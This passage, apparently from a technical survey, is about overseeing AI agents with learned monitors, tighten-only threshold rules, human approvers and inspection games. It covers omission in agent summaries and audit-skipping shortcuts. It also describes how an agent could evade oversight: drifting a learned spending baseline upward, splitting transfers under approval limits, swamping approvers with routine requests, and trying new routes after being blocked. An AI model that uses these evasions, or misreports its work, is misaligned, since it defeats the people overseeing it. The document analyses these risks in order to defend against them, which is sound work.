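The method's main weakness for oversight is its assumption that an attacker cannot influence how often the tools fail. An agent could change the failure rate just by choosing what to give them. Suppose the redaction tool removes names from text but misses them in images. An agent might turn a report into images because they are easier to email, or because it has found that the tool misses names there. In both cases, the tool's 10% failure rate no longer applies. The method does not assume independence, but it still relies on the agent's response staying stable.

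### How far language models share errors

An overseer might use a second language model to check the first. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar such models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

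Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both give the same wrong answer 0.3% of the time, so they would agree 81.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 87% of the time, their similarity is 0.30. A value of 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in its answers.

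One study compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. It divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar errors. Using models from different companies therefore does not guarantee independent checks.

Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to judge answers from 39 models without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this was because similar models were also more accurate, but when the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model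 scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

These models are now well behind the best ones, and the study does not show whether the trend has continued. Errors on exam questions may also overlap more or less than errors in spotting an agent's violations. The results therefore do not give a value of ρ for the earlier formula, but they are a good reason not to assume that it is zero. An overseer can reduce the overlap by combining checks that fail for different reasons. For example, a persuasive explanation from the agent might mislead two language-model judges, but it would not change the supplier's bill.

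### An overseer that writes its own rules

Some overseers change their own checks as they work. The Self-Improving Safety Framework, which Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, describes as a MAPE-K loop, does this for a language model that answers users' requests. It works as follows:

1. A fast filter compares the request with its current rules and blocks it if one matches.
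2. Otherwise, the supervised model writes an answer.
3. A judge, GPT-4o, reads the request and the answer before the user receives anything.
4. If the judge finds the answer harmful, the system withholds it, and GPT-4 Turbo writes a new rule for the filter.

A rule either matches a pattern of words or measures how close a request's meaning is to that of an earlier harmful request. New rules take effect without human approval, but people can switch them off individually.

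Slater tested the system with 520 harmful requests from the standard AdvBench collection. The supervised model, Mistral 7B, had no safety training. Each of five trials began with no rules and ended with about 240. The table compares the trials' average result with the results of two fixed filters.

| System | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word patterns | 84.62% | 1.73% |
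| Llama Guard 4, a trained safety filter | 7.88% | 43.08% |
| Self-Improving Safety Framework | 0.27% | 4.38% |

The low success rate is mostly due to the judge, which does not learn. Slater acknowledges that the rate would stay low even without the filter and its rules. The benefit of learning is speed, because the filter takes about 15 milliseconds and the judge takes about a second. In another test, the system learned from 260 requests and then stopped writing rules. The filter blocked 178 of the next 260 harmful requests, the judge caught 81, and one got through. With the learned rules alone, as many as 82 might have succeeded.

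This helps anyone who has to certify the system, because the safety claim rests mainly on a part that stays the same. But the system's owner does not control GPT-4o, and an update to it could invalidate the claim. The 0.27% figure also depends on how well the judge recognises harm, because Slater used the judge both to prevent harm and to measure how well that worked. In a separate test, the judge caught all 200 harmful examples, which puts its miss rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence.

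The learned rules have more effect on false alarms. One blocks any request in which a word such as "crack" or "hack" comes shortly before "passwords" or "security", so it would also block an administrator who asked how attackers crack passwords. The 4.38% in the table covers only the learned rules, and the judge wrongly flagged another 4% of harmless examples in its own test. An attacker could exploit the learning process by sending requests that lead the system to write overly broad rules. Slater did not test this, and the harmful requests were all direct and one message long. The results therefore provide little evidence about an AI agent that can spread a harmful task over many small steps.

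### Learning when to learn again

A managing system that uses machine learning can also become less accurate when conditions start to differ from its training data. *Lifelong Self-Adaptation* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2022) addresses this by adding a layer above the managing system. This layer monitors the learning model and the data it receives, detects when they no longer match, and updates the model. The layer also builds up knowledge of the conditions the system has met.

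In the server pool, the overseer might have learned a model of normal daily bills. If the site's readership doubles, the extra layer would detect that bills no longer fit the model and retrain it, so the overseer would stop raising false alarms. But the bills would also stop fitting the model if the agent started to waste money, and retraining would then teach the overseer to accept the waste. The layer can distinguish the two causes only if it has evidence the agent does not control, such as the number of readers.

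### How an agent can move its own limits

If an overseer learns normal spending from past bills, a gradual rise can carry its limits a long way. Suppose the overseer raises an alarm when a daily bill is more than 10% above the running average, which starts at €100. Each new bill has a weight of 0.1 in the average. If the agent always spends 9% more than the average, the average rises by 0.9% a day. After 100 days it is

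€100 × 1.009^100 ≈ €245

and the overseer has not raised a single alarm. An agent does not need a strategy to cause this, since a gradual habit of renting slightly larger machines would have the same effect. A strategic agent that had discovered the rule could do it deliberately. A fixed cap of €150 would stop the rise after about five weeks.

### RiskGate's tighten-only rule

RiskGate limits this risk by allowing most automatic changes only in the direction of more restriction. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, published the design in April. It starts from the idea that an overseer should allow an action only if

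estimated capacity ≥ estimated unobserved risk + safety margin

Capacity here is an estimate, from past behaviour, of how well the agent can be expected to act. Unobserved risk is risk that does not show up when the overseer examines one action by itself. Marín and Chaudhary divide it into three parts:

- **Uncertainty:** the agent's behaviour may have drifted away from its usual pattern.
- **Structural bias:** the overseer may treat some groups of users worse than others.
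- **Reality gap:** actions that look harmless separately may be harmful in sequence.

Each of the three parts has its own check. In an example of the reality gap, an agent makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 limit that would require a second approval. The measure of drift reaches only about 0.002, against a threshold of 0.085. A check on the whole sequence blocks the fifth transfer. The stated conditions for that check are at least three transfers to one destination, each below the limit, with a total above it, so the third transfer would already have met them.

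Once any check has blocked an action, no later check can allow it. A program called the Autopilot adjusts the thresholds over time. It may lower a threshold, leave it alone or stop the agent, but it may not raise a threshold. Marín and Chaudhary argue that an overseer able to raise its own thresholds could be manipulated into seeing less danger. For example, drift of 0.06 is 71% of a threshold of 0.085, but only 35% of one twice as high. They prove that the Autopilot always has a permitted move, because it can always stop the agent. They describe this result as deliberately weak, and it does not guarantee that the agent can keep working.

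The main drawback is that the Autopilot cannot undo restrictions it imposed unnecessarily. Suppose the agent starts with a spending limit of €500 a day, and one false alarm a month makes the overseer cut the limit by 10%. After a year, the limit is €141, and a person has to restore it. An attacker could also provoke false alarms until the agent became useless or the Autopilot stopped it.

RiskGate has a partial exception to the rule. A separate learning program chooses among seven or eight preset thresholds for detecting drift, and it can slowly move to a looser one as it gains experience. The loosest preset limits how far it can go, but a strategic agent could still behave well to encourage the move. The program scores each decision as follows:

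| Decision | Action was a real problem | Action was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Block or flag | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| Allow | −1.0 | +0.5 |

Marín and Chaudhary present these scores as cautious, arguing that missed fraud costs far more than a false alarm. But the penalty for a false alarm is twice the penalty for a miss. When the rewards for correct decisions are included, either error scores 2.5 points less than the right decision. The program therefore gains from blocking an action only when the action is more likely than not to be a problem, which is a poor rule for actions that would do severe harm.

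The tighten-only rule also covers only thresholds, not every measurement the overseer uses with them. In the spending example, the 10% margin never changed, but the permitted bill more than doubled because the average rose. To prevent this, the owner would have to keep the baseline constant too, or add an absolute cap.

Marín and Chaudhary's other worked example shows that an overseer's own learning can cause harm. An agent handles 500 loan applications, and the program that learns thresholds gradually blocks more applications from a minority group. Without intervention, the block rate for this group would rise from 12% to 38%, while the rate for everyone else stayed at 12%. The Autopilot steps in after 300 applications, whereas a standard statistical test would detect the difference at about 408. An overall health score was much less useful, because good results on the other measures hid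 the growing bias. When the Autopilot stepped in, the score predicted 1,219 more applications before trouble, but the bias would have passed its limit after 181 more.

Both examples are calculations with assumed numbers. Marín and Chaudhary did not measure how often RiskGate detects problems, how many false alarms it raises or how much useful work it prevents. They checked the design against 11 failures of AI agents from an earlier study, *Agents of Chaos*, and judged its coverage high for two, partial for eight and low for one. They also note that some forms of deception may not fit any of the three parts of unobserved risk.

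Under the tighten-only rule, an owner could limit the effect of false alarms by making automatic restrictions temporary. A limit lowered to €450 by a false alarm would later return automatically to €500, the last value a person approved, but never go above it. This would depart from the strict form of RiskGate's rule. An agent that knew the expiry date could wait for it, but would regain only what a person had already allowed. The owner would need new evidence to raise the approved limit itself.

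## People as part of the feedback loop

An owner who decides whether to raise a spending limit is part of the feedback loop, and so is an operator who takes over when the overseer stops the agent. Designers of self-adaptive software have usually kept people's involvement small and, as Hezavehi and colleagues point out, expect software to make most of the decisions. But people can notice problems that no sensor measures, choose between remedies, and make physical changes that software cannot.

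A person can supervise the agent that maintains the server pool as an approver, a watcher or a goal-setter. An approver must agree to each action before it runs. A watcher lets the agent work and may interrupt it. A goal-setter decides what the agent should achieve and leaves the rest to the agent and the overseer. Researchers often call an approver "in the loop" and a watcher "on the loop". *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) describes the watcher's job as supervising generally and intervening when a decision looks questionable.

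The roles differ most when the person does nothing. If an approver is away, the agent waits and the site may stay slow, whereas an agent whose watcher is away keeps acting unsupervised. A goal-setter may learn of a mistake only from the result.

Most people who program with an agent are closest to goal-setters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. People who knew more about the task delegated more. Experts' instructions led to about 12 actions each, compared with 5 for novices.

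### Opportunity, willingness and capability

Before a managing system involves a person, it needs to estimate whether that person will help. *The multiple-asymmetric-utility system model* (Eskins and Sanders, 2011) provided the categories for this estimate, which are the person's opportunity, willingness and capability to do the task. The paper offered its model as an alternative to computer security models that either left people out or assumed that the system did not affect their behaviour.

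Cámara, Moreno and Garlan (2015), in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, turned these categories into numbers. Opportunity is whether the operator can do the task at all, which in their example means being on site and not busy. Willingness covers passing conditions such as stress, and capability covers lasting ones such as training. If the operator has the opportunity, then

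probability of success = willingness × capability

Willingness falls linearly from 1 at a stress level of 0 to 0 at a stress level of 10. Capability is 1 for training levels above 0.8, equals the training level between 0.4 and 0.8, and is a third of the training level below 0.4. The probability that an operator succeeds is willingness times capability. With a stress level of 3 and training of 0.7, it is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. With the same stress level and training of 0.3, it is 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%.

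The test system was DCAS, industrial software that collects readings from sensors at wind and solar power plants. When new devices join and the existing processing machines are full, DCAS needs another machine. It can switch on a spare one automatically, which adds capacity for 80 requests per second. An operator can add capacity for 150 requests per second by also redistributing the old devices, but this takes longer. The plan involving the operator allows 50 seconds, then falls back on the automatic method if the operator has failed.

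Cámara and colleagues used a probabilistic model checker to calculate each plan's total utility for many combinations of stress and training, weighting speed at 80% and cost at 20%.

| Policy | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Always use the automatic method | 112.75 |
| Always ask the operator first | 114.66 |
| Choose the better plan for the operator's stress and training | 118.17 |

The operator was the better choice in about 45% of the combinations, but never when the operator's training was below 0.4, even with no stress. Choosing the better plan for each combination gave an average gain of 5.42, or 4.8%, over always using the automatic method. The paper reports this improvement as 8.93, or 7.94%, but 8.93 is the average gap between the better plan and the worse one.

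These results come from assumed curves and involved no live operators. Every combination of stress and training also counts equally, so the 45% does not predict how often a real plant should call its operator.

The model needs changes before an overseer of AI agents can use it. The DCAS operator carries out a repair, whereas an approver judges an agent's proposal. The operator's stress also stays constant during a run, so repeated requests do not tire the operator. Cámara and colleagues assume that the operator and the system work together. They note that people may have motives of their own, but they do not consider software that might work against the operator.

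### When asking is worth the wait

Suppose the overseer can act alone and be right 85% of the time, or ask a person who is right 95% of the time but answers in time in only 60% of cases. A right decision scores +100, a wrong one −100, and no answer 0, because the chance to act has passed. The average scores are

acting alone: 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 70

asking: 0.60 × (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100) = 54

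The person is more accurate, but asking still does worse. It pays only if timely answers exceed 70/90, or about 78%.

Now suppose the penalty for an error is 1,000, perhaps because the action would delete customer records. Acting alone scores 85 − 150 = −65, while asking scores 0.60 × (95 − 50) = 27. With the same person and the same delays, asking scores higher than acting alone once the penalty exceeds about 233. Above 1,900, the person's 5% error rate brings the score for asking below zero too, so the overseer should refuse the action without asking.

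The overseer may also have time to act after waiting in vain, as in the DCAS plan. The table adds this option.

| Policy | Error costs 100 | Error costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 70 | −65 |
| Ask, and do nothing without an answer | 54 | 27 |
| Ask, and act alone without an answer | 82 | 1 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 |

When errors do little harm, the best policy is to ask first and act alone if no one answers, provided that the delay itself does no harm. When errors do serious harm, acting without an answer loses almost all the benefit of asking. An overseer therefore needs a rule for what the agent does when no one answers, as well as a rule for when it asks. A late answer may also describe a situation that no longer exists, so approvals need expiry times.

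### Explanations cost time too

An operator who understands why the system proposes an action can judge it better, but reading an explanation delays the action. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) treats deciding when to explain as a planning problem. It describes an explanation by its effect on the operator's ability to carry out an adaptation, and calculates whether including it improves the system's overall utility. The test case is a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a site with requests.

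The scores from the previous example show why a full explanation is only sometimes worth its delay. Suppose a short alert gets a timely answer 80% of the time, and 85% of those answers are right. A full explanation raises accuracy to 95% but lowers timely answers to 60%. If an error subtracts 100 points, the short alert scores 56 and the explanation 54, so the alert is slightly better. If an error subtracts 1,000 points, the short alert scores −52 and the explanation 27.

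A managing system can avoid some of the delay by warning the operator early. Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021), in *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*, calculate when advance notice would help an operator understand the context before a task arrives. A progress report from the project, *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (2021), lists several factors to consider, including the possibility that the operator ignores the notice.

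*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) derives requirements for such explanations from traffic scenarios. In one scenario, a person asks for information to cross an intersection safely. The timing and presentation of an explanation should adapt to the person while the system runs, and an explanation that someone requests must be correct. Correctness is harder to achieve when an AI agent explains its own plan than when a traffic system reports its own signals.

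### How often approvers catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they engage more with questions about what to do than with permission requests, but they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

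In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work on programming tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also published the result to support making the automated check its default. But 13.6% is so low that a more careful group could catch three times as many of the commands and still miss most of them.

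The testers and the automated check also often missed the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that the check missed, or about 5%. If the errors had been independent, they would have caught about 16. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These figures lower the value of asking. Suppose 15% of the agent's proposals are wrong, and an approver accepts every good proposal but catches only 13.6% of the wrong ones. The approver is right 87% of the time instead of 95%. If the penalty for an error is 1,000 and 60% of answers arrive in time, the score for asking is about −26, so the overseer would do better to refuse such actions outright.

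Other approvers have done much better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares people who approve each action, people whose assistant decides when to ask, and people who write standing rules. Those who approved each action accepted only 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw. Each of them saw seven such actions, while Anthropic's testers saw one. People may look harder once they have found something wrong, which could explain the difference, but the tasks and actions also differed.

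In the initial randomised sample, standing rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% interval about 10 to 40 points). Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Letting the assistant decide when to ask blocked about 6 points less than approving each action, a gap that could easily arise by chance with groups of 44 and 34 people.

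### Experience and workload

People change roles as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns (the work Claude does before it stops). Anthropic interprets both increases as a shift from approving actions to active monitoring.

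The interruption rate only partly supports that reading. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These reasons suggest that people pay attention to the work, but they do not show how many harmful actions a person watching would catch. Users who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early.

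People are involved in a smaller share of an agent's actions on harder tasks. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. In Claude Code, however, people interrupt more often as tasks get more complex.

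Workload also affects people who keep approving requests. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people rather than from the same people as they tired. But the drop fits *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which interviewees and survey participants described giving up reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Many users stop reviewing altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off.

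*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while also checking the agent's accuracy and foreseeing the consequences of its actions. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people, found that participants could describe paying less attention but might not recognise it as it happened. An overseer therefore cannot rely on a tired approver to ask for a break.

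*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited budget that every request draws on. Suppose an overseer that refers every command to a person achieves the 5% catch rate, while one that refers only a few achieves 17%. If the few include 70% of the dangerous commands, the person catches

0.70 × 17% ≈ 12%

of all dangerous commands, more than twice as many as before. The overseer would still need another safeguard for the rest.

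Careful reviewers may disagree about which actions are dangerous. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for the same paper, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A figure such as "right 95% of the time" therefore depends on a standard that the owner may have to set.

There is still little evidence from ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on human oversight as either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Usage data from real work rarely show which approvals were mistakes. Experiments do show this, but the work they involve is less realistic.

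### When the agent decides what the person sees

In the DCAS model, the operator's opportunity, willingness and capability come from outside the software. An AI agent can influence its supervisor's opportunity by choosing when to ask, willingness by how many requests it makes, and capability by what it tells them. The agent's conduct therefore also changes the supervisor's behaviour, which breaks the stable-response assumption in an unusual way.

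An agent's summary is a sensor that the agent can write to, and it can mislead without containing a lie. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models sometimes failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. A person who reads only the summary has no reason to ask about an omitted obstacle, such as a missing file. A fluent summary may also speed up bad decisions. Suppose a person gives a timely answer to a reassuring summary 90% of the time, but only 85% of those answers are right. If each error subtracts 1,000 from the score, the score is about −59, worse than the −52 for the short alert, because the person approves more mistakes in time for them to take effect.

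Letting the agent decide when to ask has some advantages, because the agent often has the best information about where an instruction is unclear. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations, but tries to keep it from pausing so often that it is no longer useful. But only 11% of Claude's pauses in Anthropic's usage data were to request approval or confirmation before an action. Most of the others were to offer a choice of approaches, gather test results or obtain missing details.

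An agent that decides when to consult a person can fail to ask about a harmful action because it does not recognise the mistake. Suppose 100 of its actions would be harmful and it asks about 60 of them. A person who recognises 95% of the harmful actions it asks about would stop 57, and the other 43 would go through. Perfect judgement by the person would stop only 3 more, while asking about the other 40 would stop 38 more. Those 40 would be missing from the person's record, which contains only the actions the agent asked about.

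A strategic agent could make matters worse by sending 50 routine requests before the important one. A goal-pursuing agent might unintentionally have the same effect by splitting a repair into many small commands. The overseer can limit both by deciding for itself when to involve a person. It could refer every action that has no adequate fallback, group the routine requests, and add a random sample of actions the agent did not ask about. The sample would help estimate how much the agent's requests leave out.

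The approver also needs information from outside the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request showed a command rather than its effect on the files. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

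For the server pool, the overseer could put the following next to the agent's request.

| What the approver needs to know | What the agent might write | Independent information |
|---|---|---|
| What the command will change | "Routine clean-up" | The files that changed when the overseer ran the command on a copy |
| What it will cost | An estimate | The supplier's price and the bill so far this month |
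| Whether anyone can undo it | "There is a backup" | The date of the last backup that the overseer restored successfully |
| Whether someone has already refused it | Nothing | The gateway's record of refusals that involve the same files or accounts |

The record of refusals would have helped one practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?*. After several refusals, the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

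More information also takes longer to read, so its arrangement matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) presents an approval screen that contains the same facts as a chronological log but links earlier actions to their combined consequences. An approver asked to let an agent email a file could then see that the agent had copied customers' addresses into it an hour earlier.

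An owner could go further and hide the agent's explanation until the approver has seen the independent evidence. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution, in which Anthropic's automated check ignores the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. A person may still need the explanation to understand why the agent wants to rewrite a traffic rule. The overseer can check the factual parts, such as whether the servers were overloaded, and mark any that its own measurements contradict.

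## Treating the supervised component as a player in a game

A Markov chain learned from past runs shows an overseer how often an agent has broken rules, but not how often it would break them under different supervision. Game theory addresses this by modelling the agent as a player whose choices depend on its goals and on what it expects the overseer to do.

### An inspection game

In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another player obeys rules that it has a reason to break. Such games have applications in arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion, according to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014).

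Suppose the agent that maintains the server pool can save work by skipping the tests after a repair. The agent gains 1 from this shortcut if nobody audits the repair, and loses 4 if the overseer does. The overseer loses 1 by auditing, but an audit prevents the loss of 20 that an undetected shortcut would cause.

| | Overseer audits | Overseer does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the shortcut | Agent −4, overseer −1 | Agent +1, overseer −20 |
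| Agent does the tests | Agent 0, overseer −1 | Agent 0, overseer 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the overseer never audits, the agent should always take the shortcut. The overseer should then always audit, so the agent should stop, and the audits become a waste of money. In the only equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, both choose at random. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes this as a general feature of inspection games. Some violations and some inspections therefore always remain.

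If the overseer audits with probability q, the shortcut earns the agent an average of

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 4 = 1 − 5q

This equals 0, the payoff for doing the tests, when q is 20%. If the agent takes the shortcut with probability p, the overseer loses 20p on average by not auditing and 1 by auditing. These losses are equal when p is 5%. In equilibrium, the overseer therefore audits 20% of repairs and the agent takes the shortcut in 5% of them.

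Each player's rate depends on the other player's payoffs. The 5% is the rate at which auditing is exactly as worthwhile as not auditing, so it doesn't measure how strong the agent's incentive is to take the shortcut.

### Cutting audits because shortcuts look rare

Over 1,000 repairs, the overseer audits 200 and finds about 10 shortcuts. In almost half of such samples, chance will give it fewer than 10, and the audits will then seem to cost more than they save. Suppose the overseer halves them. The shortcut now earns the agent an average of

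0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5

so the agent should take it every time.

| Situation over 1,000 repairs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts missed | Total cost to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% audits, in equilibrium | 50 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 10% audits, if the agent behaves as before | 50 | 45 | 1,000 |
| 10% audits, if the agent responds | 1,000 | 900 | 18,100 |

The second row is a forecast based on the stable-response assumption, and the cost in the third row is 18 times as high. The overseer would soon discover its mistake, because every audit would find a shortcut. But by the tenth audit it would have missed about 90 other shortcuts, at a cost of about 1,800. If it then audited everything until the shortcuts stopped, and cut back again because they had become rare, the cycle would repeat.

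The forecast can be badly wrong even if the agent responds much less sharply. If shortcuts rise only from 5% to 15%, the overseer misses 135 of them and the total cost is 2,800.

### What the calculation assumes

The 20% figure depends on knowing the agent's payoffs. If an undetected shortcut gains the agent g and a detected one costs it c, then

audit rate needed = g / (g + c)

If the gain were 3 instead of 1, the overseer would need to audit 43% of repairs. The formula also applies to false reports. In the data-centre example, the manager that doubled its reported values got its application a second server, worth 5. If the manager lost 20 whenever a false report was detected, the arbiter would have to check at least 20% of reports.

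It is unclear what an AI agent loses when its shortcut is detected. A fine has no effect on a language model unless someone trains the model on it or the model is otherwise disposed to avoid it. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks may lose only the gain from the shortcut. In that case c is 0 and the formula gives 100%, so the overseer has to check every action. The overseer could raise c by cancelling the work that depended on the shortcut, if finishing the task is one of the agent's goals.

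Audits can also miss violations, and the general game in *Inspection and crime prevention* allows for this. If each audit detects a shortcut with probability λ, the audit rate needed in the server pool rises from 20% to 20%/λ. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment caught 89% of dangerous commands, so at that detection rate 22.5% of repairs would need an audit. The paid testers caught 13.6%, which would require a rate of 147%, so the shortcut would still be worthwhile even if an approver that unreliable checked every repair.

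The game assumes that both players know the payoffs and choose their best response. An AI agent might respond to incentives without working out either one. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts a behaviour as "incentivized" when training makes it more likely. Its model has a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides which answers to check. With the payoffs above, its formula gives the same 20% and 5%. The paper also points out that the equilibrium is generally not stable when both players adjust gradually, as language models do in training.

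They therefore trained a solver and an auditor on programming problems while another program kept changing the rewards for both. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this reduced hallucinations by up to 52% compared with their best baselines. The result supports the idea that models respond to auditing over many rounds of training. It is weaker evidence about a deployed model that no longer learns, which can respond only through behavior it learned in training and whatever information it has about the current task.

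Some auditing research does not model how the agent responds to being audited. *PROBE* (2026) formalizes its audits of tool-using agents as a game in which only the auditor learns and the agent's policy stays fixed. This is a reasonable way to look for violations in a current agent, but it cannot show how the agent would behave after adapting to the audits.

### A hostile environment at Znn.com

Researchers on self-adaptive software have used games to plan for both opponents and bad luck. In their 2014 analysis of slow-starting servers at Znn.com, Cámara and colleagues modelled the site and its environment as two players that take turns. In each 10-second period, the environment sets how many requests arrive, up to 20. The system then adds a server, removes one or does nothing.

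A model checker calculates the utility that the system can guarantee whatever the environment does, and the utility that the system and environment could achieve by cooperating. When servers take 10 seconds to start, the guaranteed utility over 100 seconds is 53.8, compared with 99.6 under cooperation. When they take 30 seconds, the guaranteed utility falls to 45.6, while the utility under cooperation stays at 99.6.

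Cámara and colleagues treat the environment as an opponent to find the worst case, without suggesting that readers are trying to harm the site. As with Simplex, the guarantee does not depend on the opponent's motives, but it requires limits on what the opponent can do. The model caps requests both in total and per period, because an unlimited opponent would flood the site constantly. For an AI agent, the equivalent limits are its permissions and budget, and the guarantee depends on how reliably the gateway enforces them.

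Another of the paper's results gives a rough idea of how much a cautious plan loses when conditions are good. A planner that prepared for a hostile environment but ignored the server delay achieved at most 80.0 in favourable conditions, about 20% less than 99.6. Caution and ignoring the delay could both have contributed to this loss. The difference between 53.8 and 99.6 does not measure the loss from caution, since the traffic also differs.

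### What each side can observe

The Znn.com game gives both players full information about the state of the site, but real attackers and defenders often hide from each other. Investigators who found intruders in the US Office of Personnel Management's computers at first left the malicious software in place and only slowed its outgoing traffic. Removing it would have revealed that the investigators knew about the attack, and a single missed program could have let the intruders back in.

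*Modeling Observability in Adaptive Systems to Defend Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Kinneer, Wagner and colleagues, 2019) models this dilemma as a Bayesian game. The defender may face a state intelligence service, a criminal group or no attacker at all, and knows only the probability of each. An attacker chooses a stealthy or a basic method. At each step the defender can try to evict the attacker, wait, or spend resources on closer monitoring. An eviction succeeds only if it suits the attacker's method, and a failed attempt makes the attacker harder to remove.

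In the example, the defender has a 10% chance per step of identifying the stealthy method and a 90% chance of identifying the basic one. Closer monitoring raises the chance of identifying the stealthy method to only 14.5%, and an attacker using that method has a 90% chance of noticing the closer monitoring. Each of the two possible attackers has a 35% chance of being present, and there is a 30% chance of no attacker. The best strategies depend on whether the attacker can observe the defender's strategy before choosing a method.

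| | Strategy hidden from the attacker | Strategy observed by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Defender evicts at once | 33% | 26% |
| Defender waits, and evicts only after identifying the method | 67% | 74% |
| Criminal group uses the stealthy method | 81% | 100% |
| Intelligence service uses the stealthy method | 100% | 100% |

The defender never uses closer monitoring in either case. Letting the criminals observe the defender's strategy changes their behaviour more than it changes the defender's best response. Kinneer and colleagues similarly found, in 400,000 games with random settings, that how long the defender should wait depended mainly on the probability that there was no attacker and on how easy each method was to identify, and much less on whether the attacker could observe the strategy.

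Whether the attacker could observe the defender's strategy mattered more in deciding how many decoys to build. Decoys are fake systems that help to expose an attacker. If the attacker could observe the strategy, the defender should always build the maximum of 17. If the attacker could not, the defender should build none once the probability that the attacker was an intelligence service reached 65%.

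The equilibrium strategies did 20% better than choosing at random when the defender's strategy was hidden, and 22% to 32% better when it was observed. Random choice is a weak baseline, so these gains show that planning helps, but not that this model's strategies are better than a simpler plan. The researchers chose the payoffs themselves and assumed that attackers behave optimally.

The overseer of an AI agent can usually end a session more easily than a defender can remove an intruder, but its interventions also give the agent information. Suppose the overseer suspects that the agent is moving customer data to an outside server. If the overseer blocks one address, the agent learns that the gateway checks addresses and may try another. Waiting could reveal the whole route but risks losing more data. The overseer could let the transfer continue with fake data, much as the investigators slowed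 the traffic, or stop the agent and study the records.

### A water tank with a possibly hostile pump

In both of these models, the system is a single player facing an outside opponent. Zhang (2021), in *System Component-Level Self-Adaptations for Security via Bayesian Games*, argues for treating each component as a player instead, because when an attack takes over only part of a system, the other parts may be able to compensate.

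*A Game-Theoretical Self-Adaptation Framework for Securing Software-Intensive Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) builds a game into a MAPE-K loop. The analysis step estimates the probability that each component is compromised. The planning step constructs a Bayesian game in which each component's type is either cooperative or hostile, and solves it to find what each component should do.

Their main example is a water tank with a valve that lets water in, a pump that lets it out and an indicator that reports the level. An attacker may have taken over the pump in order to keep it closed. The probability that the attack has succeeded is 0.8. The game proceeds as follows:

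1. The indicator reports a low or high level.
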